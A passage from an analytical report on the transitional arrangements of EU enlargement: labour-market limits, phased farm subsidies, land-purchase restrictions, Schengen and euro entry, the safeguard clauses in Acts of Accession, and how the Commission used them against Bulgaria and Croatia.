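Caliendo and colleagues also tested the effects of all the old members in the model opening their labour markets in the same year. Opening in 2012 instead of 2004 would have cut the gains of low-skilled households in the new members by about 10%. Low-skilled households in the EU-15 would have gained 0.06% if all had waited until 2020, compared with 0.02% if all had opened in 2004. Delay would therefore have helped the people it was meant to protect, but only slightly, and the newcomers would have lost more.

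The model has important gaps. It leaves out Ireland and Sweden, two of the three countries that opened in 2004, because their survey data were incomplete. It also treats migrants and natives with the same level of education as interchangeable at work, although Brücker and colleagues found that many migrants took jobs well below their qualifications. And because the timing test shifts every country's opening date together, it cannot measure the losses from diversion or identify who bore them.

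### Undeclared work and bogus self-employment

Restrictions on ordinary jobs pushed some people into other kinds of work. In 2005 trade unions and employers' organisations told the Commission that the limits were leading to undeclared work, sham subcontracting and bogus self-employment, in which people register as self-employed but in practice work as employees. Governments with restrictions acknowledged that the limits might also have contributed to an exceptionally high number of posted workers.

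Most of the evidence is indirect. In 2010, self-employment among Bulgarians and Romanians was much more common in the United Kingdom and Germany, which restricted their access to jobs, than in Spain, which did not, or in Italy, which required no permits in major sectors. Other differences between these countries could explain part of the gap. Dutch authorities reported less illegal employment of EU-8 workers after the Netherlands opened its labour market to them in 2007. This evidence is more persuasive because it comes from the same country before and after a change.

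The limits may also have discouraged migrants from going home. The Commission suggested in 2011 that some Bulgarians and Romanians who lost their jobs in the recession had stayed abroad because they feared they would not get back in. Kahanec and Zimmermann, in *Migration in an Enlarged EU*, concluded that restrictions changed which kinds of people came but did not stop migrants from coming.

### Did the limits buy consent to enlargement?

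Since the economic benefits were so small, the case for the limits is mainly political. Every old member had to ratify the 2003 treaty, and many voters were worried. *Public Fears*, published by Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb), cites a 2004 survey in which only 28% of Germans welcomed enlargement and 75% expected it to raise unemployment. The promise of up to seven years of protection probably made the treaty easier for the German government to defend.

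This is a plausible inference, but no parliament voted on a version of the 2003 treaty without the limits, so nobody knows whether one would have rejected it. The limits also did not calm fears in every country. In France, the "Polish plumber" became a symbol of the threat to local jobs and contributed to the vote against the EU's proposed constitution in May 2005. France was still restricting Polish employees at the time, but the limits did not cover self-employed plumbers.

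This reassurance required giving the new members a lower status. Unlike Cypriots, Poles could not work freely across the EU, so many could reasonably feel like second-class members. In 2005 almost all the EU-8 governments asked for the limits to end. They called free movement a fundamental right and pointed out that their citizens had not flooded western labour markets. It is unclear how much lasting resentment the limits caused.

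There is good evidence that Germany's restrictions sent more workers to Britain, although how many is uncertain. The idea that this made immigration a grievance and led the British to vote for Brexit in 2016 is conjecture as far as these studies go, since they estimate migration and wages but not votes. The welfare loss that Caliendo and colleagues found for low-skilled British households seems too small to explain much by itself. Voters may have cared more about the speed of the change, the pressure on local schools and housing, or the forecast that the government had relied on. But 12 years and a financial crisis separate Britain's opening of its labour market from the referendum, so it is hard to isolate the effect of Germany's decision.

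The same argument has returned with Montenegro, whose draft terms allow limits for up to nine years. Zweers (2026), in *Challenge accepted?*, written for the Dutch research institute Clingendael, criticises going beyond seven years. He points out that people from the candidate countries already work in the EU, often in unregulated ways that harm both sides. He would prefer members and candidates to agree on a joint policy before entry, which could encourage temporary migration and plan for housing, healthcare and schools. He argues that long limits after entry would not make the EU more competitive.

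Supporters of longer limits can reply that every member state has to ratify an accession treaty, and that worried voters need a promise they can understand. A joint policy on migration is harder to explain than a ban for a fixed number of years. But governments could offer both, and Zweers's proposal would start to help before the country joins.

Migration from Montenegro would be small. Between 2003 and 2010, about 7% of the population of Bulgaria and Romania moved to other member states. If Montenegrins moved at the same rate, about 42,000 people would leave over seven years, spread across 27 countries. The case for reassurance is much stronger for Ukraine, which has tens of millions of people. But if governments again open their labour markets at different times, the first to do so may receive many more workers than they expect, as Britain did in 2004.

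## Which other rights and payments were phased in after entry?

New members also had to wait for full farm subsidies, for the end of border checks and for the euro. They asked for other delays themselves, mainly to stop foreigners from buying their land and to put off expensive environmental rules.

| Delay | Who wanted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Full farm payments | Old members | On a fixed date: 2013 for the 2004 entrants, 2016 for Bulgaria and Romania |
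| Foreigners' right to buy farmland | New members | On fixed dates between 2011 and 2016, though several countries then brought in new restrictions |
| Some environmental rules | New members | On fixed dates, such as the end of 2015 for some Lithuanian plants |
| End of border checks | Old members | By a unanimous Council decision |
| The euro | Old members, which had faced the same tests | By economic tests and a Council decision; some countries are still outside |

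### Farm payments

The EU supports farmers' incomes with subsidies called direct payments. As the European Court of Justice recounts in *Republic of Poland v Council of the European Union* (2007), Poland offered several times to apply all the EU's agricultural market rules from the day it joined if its farmers had full access to the subsidies. In January 2002 the Commission advised against this because it thought full payments would slow the restructuring of farming in the new members, create imbalances with the rest of the economy and encourage speculation.

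That October, EU leaders agreed that new members would get 25% of the full rate in 2004, 30%, 35% and 40% in the next three years, and then ten percentage points more each year until they reached 100% in 2013. According to a statement in the Oireachtas (2002), the Irish parliament, the plan was unlikely to have much effect on farming in the old members because it would stay within "a framework of financial stability". Poland held out until the Copenhagen summit in December, but the schedule didn't change.

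The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1782/2003* (2003) allowed governments in the new member states to top up the payments, normally to 55% of the full rate in 2004, 60% in 2005 and 65% in 2006. From 2007 they could add up to 30 percentage points to the EU's share, to a maximum total of 100%. The table applies these rules to a farm that would have received €10,000 a year in an old member state.

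| Year | EU payment | With the largest standard top-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | €2,500 | €5,500 |
| 2005 | €3,000 | €6,000 |
| 2006 | €3,500 | €6,500 |
| 2007 | €4,000 | €7,000 |
| 2008 | €5,000 | €8,000 |
| 2009 | €6,000 | €9,000 |
| 2010 | €7,000 | €10,000 |
| 2011 | €8,000 | €10,000 |
| 2012 | €9,000 | €10,000 |
| 2013 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

Over the first nine years the EU would have paid this farm €48,000 instead of €90,000, a loss of €42,000. The largest top-ups would have reduced the loss to €18,000. A government could instead match what it had paid farmers before entry, plus ten percentage points, again up to the full EU rate. Either way, the government needed the Commission's authorisation.

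The size of the top-ups was among the last things the governments settled. Two days before the Copenhagen summit, the Council's presidency was offering Poland and Hungary ten percentage points less for each year than they finally got, according to a paper sent to the Folketingets Europaudvalg (2002), the Danish parliament's European affairs committee. Under that offer, a government could take part of the money from its EU rural development funds until 2006, but had to pay for the top-ups itself from 2007. The main concession the new members won on direct payments was therefore permission to top them up with more of their own money.

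The top-ups also weaken the official case for the schedule, which was that a sudden rise in farm incomes would hold back restructuring. The final deal let governments more than double the EU's payment in 2004, and it should not matter much for restructuring whether the money comes from the EU or from Poland. The cost to the EU budget was probably at least as important a reason for the schedule as the effect on Polish farms.

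The EU phased in some of the farmers' obligations too. In the old members, farmers could lose part of their payments if they broke certain EU rules on the environment, food safety or animal welfare. New members that chose a simplified scheme, which paid a flat amount per hectare, did not have to apply this penalty before 2009, and it did not cover some of the rules until 2011.

Bulgaria and Romania followed the same percentages three years later and reached the full rate in 2016. Łazowski notes that Croatia's payments were also phased in.

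### Poland's challenge

In September 2003, five months after the accession treaty was signed, the Council reformed the EU's farm policy. It added subsidies for nuts and energy crops and extra payments for dairy farmers. In March 2004, weeks before enlargement, it decided that the phase-in schedule would cover all direct payments, including the new ones. Poland had objected throughout and asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. Latvia, Lithuania and Hungary supported Poland.

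Poland could not challenge the schedule, because the Court does not review the terms of an Act of Accession. Poland argued instead that the Council had changed those terms. The Act let the Council make "adaptations" when farm rules changed, but Poland said this power covered only technical matters. In its view, the phase-in applied only to the payments listed in the Act, so its farmers should get any new ones in full.

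The Court agreed that the power was narrow, and that an adaptation could not affect the scope of the Act's provisions or substantially alter their content. But it found that the schedule had covered all direct payments from the start and that the list Poland relied on only gave examples, so the Council had changed nothing of substance. The Court also supported this reading on practical grounds, because if new subsidies had been exempt, farmers might have abandoned their existing crops for those that paid the full rate at once.

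Poland's second argument was that farmers in old and new members deserved equal treatment from the day of entry. The Council replied that any discrimination came from the Act itself. The Court instead reasoned that equal treatment means treating comparable situations alike, and that the two groups were not comparable. Nobody in the case disputed that farming in the new members was "radically different", and the Court found that this justified introducing the subsidies gradually to avoid disrupting restructuring.

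This answer explains why some delay was lawful, but the Court did not ask whether the differences in farming justified starting at 25% or waiting until 2013. The same percentages applied to all ten countries, from Malta to Poland, and they rose each year whether or not a country's farms had changed. The Court may have seen little reason to examine these figures, since the governments had agreed on them in the treaty.

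Finally, Poland complained that the Council had acted in bad faith by undermining the compromise reached in the negotiations. The Court rejected this too, because the decision repeated the agreed schedule without extending it. When the Court dismissed the case in October 2007, Polish farmers were receiving 40% of the full rate from the EU.

An internal Commission document proposes limits on Ukraine's farm subsidies and its access to the EU food market after it joins, according to Meduza's *Ukraine's path into the EU may come with a catch* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The limits are meant to reassure current members such as Poland, France and Italy, which fear that Ukrainian grain would hurt their farmers. EUalive's *Kyiv frowns as EU eyes strict limits on Ukrainian farm access* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian government is unhappy about the plan.

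### Land

Free movement of capital normally gives EU citizens and companies the right to buy property in any member state. Land was much cheaper in most of the new members, and many of their governments feared that richer foreigners would buy it up. In Poland, a long history of domination by stronger neighbours made foreign ownership more sensitive, according to The Western Producer's *Poland agrees to land sales*. In March 2002 Poland won the right to restrict sales of farmland for 12 years.

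Most of the other new members could restrict foreigners' purchases of farmland and forests for seven years, according to a table by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Five countries, including Poland, could also restrict purchases of second homes for five years. Foreigners who had come to farm could usually buy farmland despite these limits. Hungary, for example, required them to have lived and farmed there for three years, and Poland required them to have leased land for three or seven years, depending on the region.

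Most of the 2004 entrants with a seven-year limit could ask for up to three more years if there was good evidence that opening the market would seriously disturb it. The Commission decided on these requests, whereas old members could judge for themselves whether a disturbance justified keeping their limits on workers. Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia applied, and the Commission granted all four requests. Czechia and Estonia did not apply, and Poland had no right to an extension because it already had 12 years.

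The Commission explained its decisions in a set of questions and answers, *Veelgestelde vragen over de verlenging van de bescherming van landbouwgrond*. It expected lifting the restrictions to put pressure on land markets, but pointed out that loosening them gradually during the transitional period would have prepared those markets better. Farm payments rose every year, whereas a country could keep its land restrictions unchanged until the last day and then ask for more time because it was not ready.

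Several countries replaced the restrictions when they expired. In 2013 Hungary passed a law cancelling rights of usufruct (rights to use someone else's land and keep the proceeds) unless the holder was related to the owner. The law took effect on 1 May 2014, the day after Hungary's transitional period ended. The European Court of Justice's *Rights of usufruct over agricultural land in Hungary* (2024) confirmed that EU law allowed the reinstatement of rights that Hungary had unlawfully deleted, even if their original registration had been unlawful.

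In spring 2015 the Commission opened infringement proceedings over the land laws of Hungary, Bulgaria, Slovakia, Latvia and Lithuania. Bulgaria required buyers to have lived in the country for five years. In January 2024 the Court found that this requirement unjustifiably restricted the movement of capital, as Agence Europe's *Bulgarian law on acquisition of agricultural land infringes EU law* (2024) reports. Bulgaria's transitional period had ended ten years earlier.

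EU law allows governments to regulate land sales, for instance to keep land in agricultural use, so not every new restriction was an evasion. But for a foreign buyer, the effect can be much the same as under the old restrictions. Poland's 12-year transitional period ended in 2016, and people who are not individual farmers still find it almost impossible to buy farmland there, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Dzierżawą na dekady można będzie obejść zakaz nabycia ziemi rolnej* (2026). A planned law would let anyone, including foreign companies, lease it for up to 30 years.

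Moldova, which is negotiating to join, has asked for a 30-year ban on selling farmland and forests to foreigners, according to BlackSeaNews' *Молдова попросила у ЄС 30-річний мораторій на продаж сільгоспземель іноземцям*. That is two and a half times as long as Poland's.

### Environmental and food rules

Environmental delays had the more practical purpose of allowing time to pay for and install the equipment that power stations needed to meet new emission limits. Many plants in the new member states needed this work at the same time, and the extra years for large plants in three Lithuanian cities spread the cost. Van Elsuwege found that the delays for farming and the environment were among the longest in the 2003 treaty, while those for the free movement of goods were relatively short.

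Delays like these can give producers in the new members an advantage, since their competitors elsewhere have to pay for the higher standard. For some foods, the Commission dealt with this by requiring producers in the new members to sell only in their own country or to mark the products specially. It could do so because, for the first three years after entry, it had the power to adopt extra transitional measures on farming and on animal and plant health.

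Some exceptions protected local habits. The presidency's package for Copenhagen included a lower tax on fruit spirits that distilleries made for Hungarian fruit growers, up to 50 litres per household a year. Lithuania could keep its own rules on the fat content of drinking milk until January 2009.

### Schengen and the euro

Under the 2003 Act of Accession, as under Croatia's later one, only some of the Schengen rules applied from the day of entry, including those on guarding the EU's external borders. The old members refused to delay these rules, so Poland had to require visas from Ukrainians, who had previously entered without them. The new members therefore had to guard the common border before their citizens could cross the internal borders freely.

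Before border checks end, an evaluation tests, among other things, whether the country controls its borders effectively and can use the shared police database. Under the European Union's *Act concerning the conditions of accession*, the Council must then consult the European Parliament and decide unanimously, with the newcomer's own government taking part in the decision. A country that passes the evaluation has no automatic right to join the area without border checks. Once it joins, it can veto the entry of later candidates.

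The EU-8 and Malta entered the Schengen area in December 2007, less than four years after joining the EU. Croatia, which joined the EU in 2013, did not enter Schengen until January 2023.

The tests for adopting the euro are mostly numerical and cover inflation, government deficits and debt, long-term interest rates and the exchange rate. A country must keep its currency within the normal limits of the EU's exchange-rate mechanism for at least two years without devaluing it, so none of the 2004 entrants could adopt the euro before 2006. The Council decides by qualified majority whether a country has passed, although all the euro members must agree on its conversion rate. This gives a single government less room to object than in Schengen, and published figures make a purely political refusal harder to defend.

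Slovenia adopted the euro in 2007 and Lithuania in 2015, but Poland, Czechia and Hungary still use their own currencies. Like Sweden, they can put off joining indefinitely by staying out of the exchange-rate mechanism, in which a country must spend two years before adopting the euro. The other members gain little leverage over a country by withholding something it does not want.

### A date or a vote

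A new member receives some rights on a fixed date, and usually nobody can block them. Other rights take effect only after the other members vote to grant them. In 2004 a Polish farmer could work out what share of the full subsidy the EU would pay in 2011, and plan investments or borrow on that basis. A Polish haulier could not know when lorries would stop queuing at the German border, because that depended on a vote.

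The dated schedule set a Polish farmer's payment as a percentage of whatever farmers in the old member states were receiving at the time, so later reforms could still change the amount. But no government could delay the next increase because it was unhappy with Poland.

Because the dates were fixed in advance, the old members lost their leverage. Under the schedule, payments to Hungarian farmers would have reached 100% in 2013 even if Hungary had broken its other commitments. A fixed date also gives a country no reason to prepare early, and the land restrictions suggest that some governments used the time mainly to postpone the problem.

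A vote keeps up the pressure to reform, because the new member still wants something that existing members can refuse. But if the decision must be unanimous, any existing member can refuse for reasons that have little to do with the conditions. Bulgaria and Romania waited years to join Schengen after the Commission had found them ready. If countries expect such delays, the promise of a later vote gives them less reason to reform, since meeting the conditions may not be enough.

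The extension rule for farmland was a compromise between the two. The restrictions ended by default, and a country that wanted more time had to produce evidence. The Commission, rather than the other governments, decided whether to grant an extension, which could last at most three years. A similar rule could let existing members delay a newcomer's right when there was evidence of a problem, without giving each of them a veto. It would still depend on the Commission being willing to refuse requests, and the Commission approved every request to extend the farmland restrictions.

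## How do the three safeguard clauses work?

The Commission also decides when to use the three general safeguard clauses, which have appeared in every Act of Accession since 2003. They cover economic trouble, broken commitments that harm the internal market, and failures in justice and home affairs, the EU's term for cooperation between courts, police forces and border authorities. The economic clause can protect both old and new members, but the EU can use the other two only against new members.

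The European Union's *Act Concerning the Conditions of Accession of the Czech Republic* contains the 2003 version of the clauses, which applied to all ten countries that joined in 2004. The 2005 Act for Bulgaria and Romania is on EUR-Lex, and Croatia's is in the Official Journal of the European Union (2012).

| Clause | 2003 Act | 2005 Act | Croatia's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Article 37: difficulties "serious and liable to persist" in a sector, or a risk of serious decline in an area | Article 36: same test | Article 37: same test |
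| Internal market | Article 38: failure to implement commitments that causes, or may soon cause, "a serious breach of the functioning of the internal market" | Article 37: same test | Article 38: adds "a threat to the Union's financial interests" |
| Justice and home affairs | Article 39: "serious shortcomings", or an imminent risk of them, in mutual recognition in criminal and civil law | Article 38: same test | Article 39: similar test, for EU law on the whole area of freedom, security and justice |

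### The economic clause

A country can use the economic clause even if nobody has broken a rule. In 2005, for example, Denmark could have asked for protection if Polish timber had threatened to close its sawmills, and Poland could have done the same if western imports had threatened to ruin its dairies.

The country in difficulty applies to the Commission, which cannot start the procedure itself. An old member can ask only for measures aimed at new members, so Denmark could not have used the clause against timber from Sweden, another old member. The clause does not limit new members in this way.

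The Commission then decides which measures are necessary and on what conditions. If the difficulties are serious and the country expressly asks for a quick answer, the Commission must decide within five working days of receiving the request and the supporting information. The measures take effect immediately. They can depart from the EU's founding treaties, but only as far and for as long as strictly necessary, and they cannot include border controls. The Commission must also consider the interests of everyone affected and prefer the measures that disturb the market least.

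The difficulties must arise within three years of entry. The clause sets no maximum length for the measures and, unlike the other two, has no rule on whether they can continue after the third year.

Earlier accession treaties had similar clauses, including the one that France used against Greek cotton yarn in 1981. In a declaration attached to the 2003 treaty, the Commission confirmed that the new version covered farming. According to Van Elsuwege, the Commission had the problems of Polish agriculture in mind and thought that measures might include monitoring trade between Poland and other members.

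The economic clause gives the EU little influence over reform. Noutcheva (2006), in *Bulgaria and Romania's Accession to the EU*, considered it a poor way to pressure the two countries because their main problems were political.

### The internal-market clause

This clause applies only if a new member has failed to carry out a commitment from its accession negotiations and the failure causes a serious breach of the functioning of the internal market, or an imminent risk of one. A late law on paint labelling would probably not be enough by itself.

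The clause covers any commitment in a policy that concerns cross-border economic activity. *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (Subotić, 2026) lists competition, energy, transport, telecommunications, farming and food safety among the areas covered. Any member state can send the Commission a reasoned request to act, and the Commission can also act on its own initiative.

The Commission may then take "appropriate measures", a term the Acts do not define. It must lift them when the new member fulfils the commitment, and it can relax them earlier as the member makes progress.

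The new members worried that the word "commitments" might cover promises made in the negotiations but left out of the Act of Accession, such as a promise to hire a certain number of customs officers. Czechia, Estonia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovenia and Slovakia declared jointly that the clause covered only obligations under the founding treaties and the Act itself. Van Elsuwege reports that the Commission rejected this reading and promised only to hear the countries concerned before acting. The six had a reasonable point, because a country should be able to tell from the treaty which promises it can be punished for breaking.

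Noutcheva pointed out that the Commission could already enforce internal-market law by bringing infringement proceedings and by stopping EU funding for projects that broke the rules on public contracts. The clause mainly let the Commission act sooner.

### The justice and home affairs clause

Under the principle of mutual recognition, a court in one member state accepts a decision from a court in another without judging the case again. For example, if a Bulgarian court issues a European arrest warrant for someone living in the Netherlands, the Netherlands normally has to arrest that person and hand them over. This requires the Dutch authorities to trust Bulgarian courts.

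The 2003 and 2005 versions of the clause applied when a new member had serious shortcomings in carrying out the rules on mutual recognition, or was at imminent risk of them. Unlike the internal-market clause, they did not require the shortcomings to harm trade. The Commission could act at any member state's request or on its own initiative, but it had to consult the member states before deciding.

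All three versions name the temporary suspension of the relevant rules between the new member and one or more of the others as a possible measure. The Netherlands, for example, could then stop carrying out Bulgarian arrest warrants while Germany continued. Close judicial cooperation must continue in the meantime, and the Commission must lift the suspension once the new member remedies the shortcomings.

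This clause filled a larger gap than the internal-market clause did. According to Noutcheva, the EU institutions otherwise had only "soft instruments" for influencing a member in justice and home affairs. Van Elsuwege notes that the Commission did not normally have such far-reaching powers over cooperation in criminal law, and he links this to its duty to consult the member states.

### What changed for Croatia

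Croatia's internal-market clause also covered threats to the EU's financial interests, provided that they resulted from a broken commitment. Under the earlier Acts, if a government had let officials steal EU grants, the Commission would have had to show a serious breach of the internal market, or an imminent risk of one, before using the clause. Subotić argues that the addition makes the clause useful against weak financial controls and against governments that refuse to cooperate with the EU's anti-fraud office.

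The justice clause grew more. Earlier versions covered only mutual recognition, but Croatia's covered EU legislation on the whole area of freedom, security and justice, including border checks, asylum, immigration and police cooperation. Its wording was slightly narrower in another respect, because it refers only to acts that the EU institutions had adopted, while the earlier clauses also mentioned "any other relevant commitments".

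Neither clause mentions the independence of judges or the freedom of the press. Subotić explains that the governments that drafted the first versions were more concerned about protecting the single market than about democratic backsliding. He argues that the clauses, read broadly, could still cover some backsliding, because a government that manipulates its courts also damages cooperation with courts elsewhere.

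That argument is convincing for arrest warrants, because a Dutch judge has good reason to doubt a warrant from a court that takes orders from a minister. The argument is much weaker when a government takes over the public broadcaster, because the takeover could do great harm to democracy without affecting any EU law on policing or borders. This is one reason some proposals for future treaties include a separate clause on the rule of law.

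### No vote in the Council

Governments do not vote on whether to use any of the three clauses, so neither a new member nor its allies can block measures against that member. This is a major advantage over the Article 7 procedure, which one friendly government can block.

The Commission does not have to act, however, because the internal-market and justice clauses provide only that it "may" take measures. Neither clause lets a member state that requests measures force the Commission to take them. The Commission also needs national governments' cooperation in its other work, so it may hesitate to punish one of them. Because the Commission decides, no single government can veto measures, but the clauses depend on the Commission's willingness to use them.

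The Commission's duties to consult are fairly light. It must consult the member states before using the justice clause, but it does not need their agreement. The internal-market clause contains no such duty. In the declaration attached to the 2003 treaty, the Commission promised to hear the countries directly affected and take their views into account before using either clause. Van Elsuwege notes that the Court of Justice generally treats such declarations as non-binding, although it considers them when it interprets a treaty.

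The Council has a formal role only when measures end. The Commission must inform the Council in good time before lifting them and take its observations into account. Governments that still distrust the new member can therefore object, but they cannot vote to keep the measures in place.

The internal-market clause also requires measures to be proportional. The Commission must give priority to measures that disturb the market least and, where appropriate, to existing safeguards for the sector concerned. It cannot use the clause to disguise protectionism. The justice clause does not mention proportionality, but proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and the clause forbids measures that last longer than strictly necessary.

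A new member that considers the measures excessive can challenge them in the Court of Justice.

### Three years to act

The Commission can adopt measures under the internal-market and justice clauses for up to three years after a country joins. It had until the end of April 2007 for the countries that joined in 2004, until the end of 2009 for Bulgaria and Romania, and until the end of June 2016 for Croatia.

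The Commission can also invoke either clause before a country joins, if its monitoring has found a problem. The measures then take effect on the day the country joins or, under the two later Acts, on a later date if the Commission chooses one. This gives the Commission some influence while a country is waiting to join, even after every member state has ratified the treaty.

Measures can continue after the third year for as long as the problem lasts, so a country cannot escape them by waiting. But the Commission cannot use the clauses for a problem that first appears in the fourth year, however serious. The clauses allow the Commission to adapt existing measures "in response to progress", which suggests that after three years it can relax them but not tighten them.

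Subotić considers three years too short, because backsliding may begin later. For example, the Commission lost the power to use the clauses against Hungary in 2007, three years before Viktor Orbán returned to office and began to weaken the independence of the country's courts.

A short period was easier to defend when the main worry was whether new members were ready. If a country joins without a working food inspection system, this will probably become clear within three years. But a change of government can come at any time, and even ten years would only cover the first two or three elections. A longer period would also leave new members with a lower status for longer, so the case for extending it depends on how far the EU can improve the rules that apply to every member.

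### Measures that nobody had listed

The internal-market clause did not specify what a new member could lose. The Commission might restrict exports of one product or exclude the country's firms from a whole market. Before Bulgaria and Romania joined, Noutcheva described the clause as vague about which punitive measures it could trigger. Subotić argues that this uncertainty made the clause a weaker deterrent.

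Vagueness has some advantages. The Commission can fit the measure to the problem. A government that knows the exact penalty may decide it is worth accepting, and a cautious government may fear an unknown penalty more than a known one.

Subotić's argument is even stronger here, because the clauses were much clearer about the limits on the Commission than about the penalties. A government could see that any measure had to be proportional, disturb the market as little as possible and end once the problem did, so it could reasonably expect something mild.

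Croatia's Act shows that the drafters could write precise rules when they wanted to. Croatia had agreed to sell its shipyards and limit their production, and the yards could not receive new rescue aid for at least ten years after privatisation. If Croatia broke these conditions, the Commission could order it to recover the aid with compound interest. A shipyard or minister could therefore calculate in advance how much a breach would cost. Similar terms applied to a steel company that had to repay earlier aid.

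Such a rule is harder to write for the courts. Recovering the money is an obvious remedy for illegal aid, but political pressure on judges involves no equivalent sum. The drafters could still have listed the available measures from mildest to most severe, as Subotić recommends for future treaties.

### An example from complaint to lifting

Suppose a country joins the EU on 1 January 2030 with the same internal-market clause as Croatia. During its negotiations, it promised to have an official vet in each of its 100 slaughterhouses.

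In May 2032 Austria finds salmonella in chicken from the new member and learns that 40 of the slaughterhouses have no vet. It sends the Commission a reasoned request to use the safeguard clause. The Commission sends inspectors, who confirm that the new member has broken its commitment. Contaminated meat is already crossing borders, so the Commission also concludes that there is a serious breach of the functioning of the internal market.

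The Commission must next consider whether existing food-safety rules are enough. It uses them to withdraw the contaminated chicken from sale, but decides they will not solve the shortage of vets. It hears both governments. The new member replies that it is training vets as fast as it can and accuses Austria of trying to protect its own poultry farmers.

In October 2032 the Commission decides that the 40 slaughterhouses can sell their meat only within the country until they have vets. The other 60 can keep exporting. A ban on all 100 would be hard to justify as proportionate and would support the accusation of protectionism. The new member can challenge the decision in the Court of Justice, but it normally has to comply while the case continues.

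The Commission's power to adopt new measures expires at the end of December 2032, but the restriction remains. By June 2033, 25 of the 40 slaughterhouses have hired vets, and the Commission lets them export again. The last 15 follow in March 2034. The Commission tells the Council that it plans to end the restriction, considers the governments' observations and then lifts it, more than four years after the country joined.

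The result could easily have been different, because the internal-market clause, unlike the economic clause, sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a request. If the Commission had not decided until January 2033, it could no longer have used the clause, even though Austria had complained the previous May. It would have had to rely on infringement proceedings and the ordinary food-safety rules.

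### Postponing entry by a year

Article 39 of the 2005 Act also let the Council delay the entry of Bulgaria or Romania from 1 January 2007 to 1 January 2008. It could do so if the Commission's monitoring produced clear evidence of a serious risk that the country would be "manifestly unprepared" for membership in a number of important areas. The Commission had to recommend the delay, and the Council had to agree unanimously.

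The Council could also delay Romania's entry on two other grounds, both of which required only a qualified majority and a lower standard of proof. One was serious shortcomings in even one of the commitments on a special list in the Act. The other was serious shortcomings in competition policy, after a detailed assessment in autumn 2005.

Noutcheva explains that this difference arose because Bulgaria seemed readier than Romania when the two countries finished negotiating in 2004. By May 2006, Romania's government had impressed the EU with its efforts against corruption and Bulgaria's looked less committed, but Bulgaria was still harder to delay. The drafters had written their 2004 view of each country into a treaty that was hard to change. If the same voting rule had applied to both, the EU could have responded to whichever country fell behind.

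Noutcheva also doubted that a delay would achieve much. Reforming courts and reducing corruption takes longer than a year, and after that year the country would join anyway. The clause was useful mainly as a threat, and the EU would have lost most of its leverage by carrying it out.

The unanimity rule further weakened the threat to delay Bulgaria's entry. Any government could keep Bulgaria out by refusing to ratify the treaty, but once all of them had ratified it, any one of them could block a delay.

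The Council never used the clause. In its *Monitoring report on the state of preparedness for EU membership* (2006), published on 26 September, the Commission concluded that both countries would be able to take on the rights and obligations of membership in January 2007. The threat of safeguards after entry remained, as EUobserver's *Brussels puts raft of safeguards on 'historic' enlargement* (2006) reported.

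### Monitoring Croatia before entry

Croatia's Act had no equivalent postponement clause. Instead, Article 36 required the Commission to monitor all the commitments Croatia had made in its negotiations, particularly those on the courts, fundamental rights, corruption, border management, and state aid to shipyards and steel. The Commission used the six-monthly assessments, regular progress tables, expert missions, and information from member states and civil society groups.

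If the European Commission found a problem, it could send the Croatian authorities an early warning letter. If Croatia did not remedy the problem, the Commission could propose that the Council take "all appropriate measures", even before entry, according to the Commission's 2012 monitoring report on Croatia. The Council could adopt these measures by qualified majority and had to lift them in the same way once Croatia had dealt with the problem.

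Article 36 was broader than the three safeguard clauses because it covered judicial reform and fundamental rights directly. It was harder to use than the internal-market and justice clauses because the Commission needed the support of a majority of governments. But a single government could not block action against Croatia, as it could have done for Bulgaria, where unanimity was required.

The article did not specify what the measures could be or, as Subotić points out, whether they could continue after Croatia joined. The internal-market and justice clauses have explicit rules on this, so the omission may mean the drafters intended Article 36 only for the period before entry. If so, the EU's power to act directly on Croatia's courts and corruption ended the day Croatia joined, when the EU also lost its strongest leverage.

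## Did safeguards and monitoring change what new members did?

The Commission has acted against new members under the safeguard clauses twice. In January 2007 it withheld some rights from Bulgaria's airlines because of poor safety oversight, and in September 2013 it threatened Croatia with penalties over arrest warrants. Both countries fixed the problems. The clauses were also the legal basis for the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM), under which the Commission monitored courts and corruption in Bulgaria and Romania for nearly 17 years, with slower and less certain results.

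| Case | Problem | What the Commission did | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, aviation | Weak supervision of air safety | Withheld full access to the EU aviation market from 1 January 2007 | Bulgaria rebuilt its supervision | 20 months |
| Croatia, arrest warrants | A law shielding suspects in older crimes | Proposed extra monitoring and a freeze on funds on 18 September 2013 | Croatia agreed to restore its earlier law | One week to a deal, 15 weeks to the deadline for the new law |
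| Bulgaria and Romania, CVM | Weak courts and corruption | Set benchmarks and reported on progress from 2007 | Uneven reform, which Romania partly reversed between 2017 and 2019 | Nearly 17 years |

### Bulgaria's airlines

In 2005 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU body that inspects national aviation authorities, told Bulgaria that its authority had serious weaknesses. Bulgaria drew up an action plan but did not carry it out properly. In September 2006 the Commission warned that it might invoke the internal-market clause unless Bulgaria made substantial progress before joining. EASA's inspectors returned in November and found that the authority still had too few staff, most of whom lacked adequate training. On 20 December the Commission invoked the clause, according to Agence Europe's *Sofia partially excluded from internal air market* (2006).

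The measure took effect on 1 January 2007, the day Bulgaria joined. Other members did not have to recognise Bulgarian safety certificates automatically, and Bulgarian airlines did not become "Community carriers", the status that gives an airline unrestricted access to routes within the EU. Romanian airlines got that access the same day. Bulgarian airlines could still fly to the EU under existing agreements between Bulgaria and individual member states, but they did not get the wider access they had expected.

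The Commission chose not to ban any Bulgarian aircraft at that stage, because an airline can be safe even if the authority supervising it is weak. But some of the airlines were unsafe. After an inspection by officials from Bulgaria, the Commission, EASA and three other member states, Bulgaria's Ministry of Transport announced that the aviation authority was revoking the operating certificates of four companies.

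Bulgaria agreed a plan of corrections with EASA, whose inspectors returned in November 2007 and closed 44 of their 45 earlier findings on airworthiness, according to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 875/2008* (2008). Bulgaria's aviation authority had increased its airworthiness inspectors from eight to 12 and written a handbook for them. It had also removed old Soviet-designed aircraft from its register, which shrank by nearly half. The EASA inspectors raised 12 new findings, mainly about the authority's daily supervision of airlines. Bulgaria corrected these too, and EASA closed them after another visit in April 2008.

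On 15 May, Bulgaria asked the Commission to lift the measure. The Commission informed the Council in July, the Council had no objections, and the Commission lifted the measure on 8 September. Bulgarian airlines waited almost four months after the request, although EASA had already closed its findings and the Act of Accession required measures to last no longer than strictly necessary.

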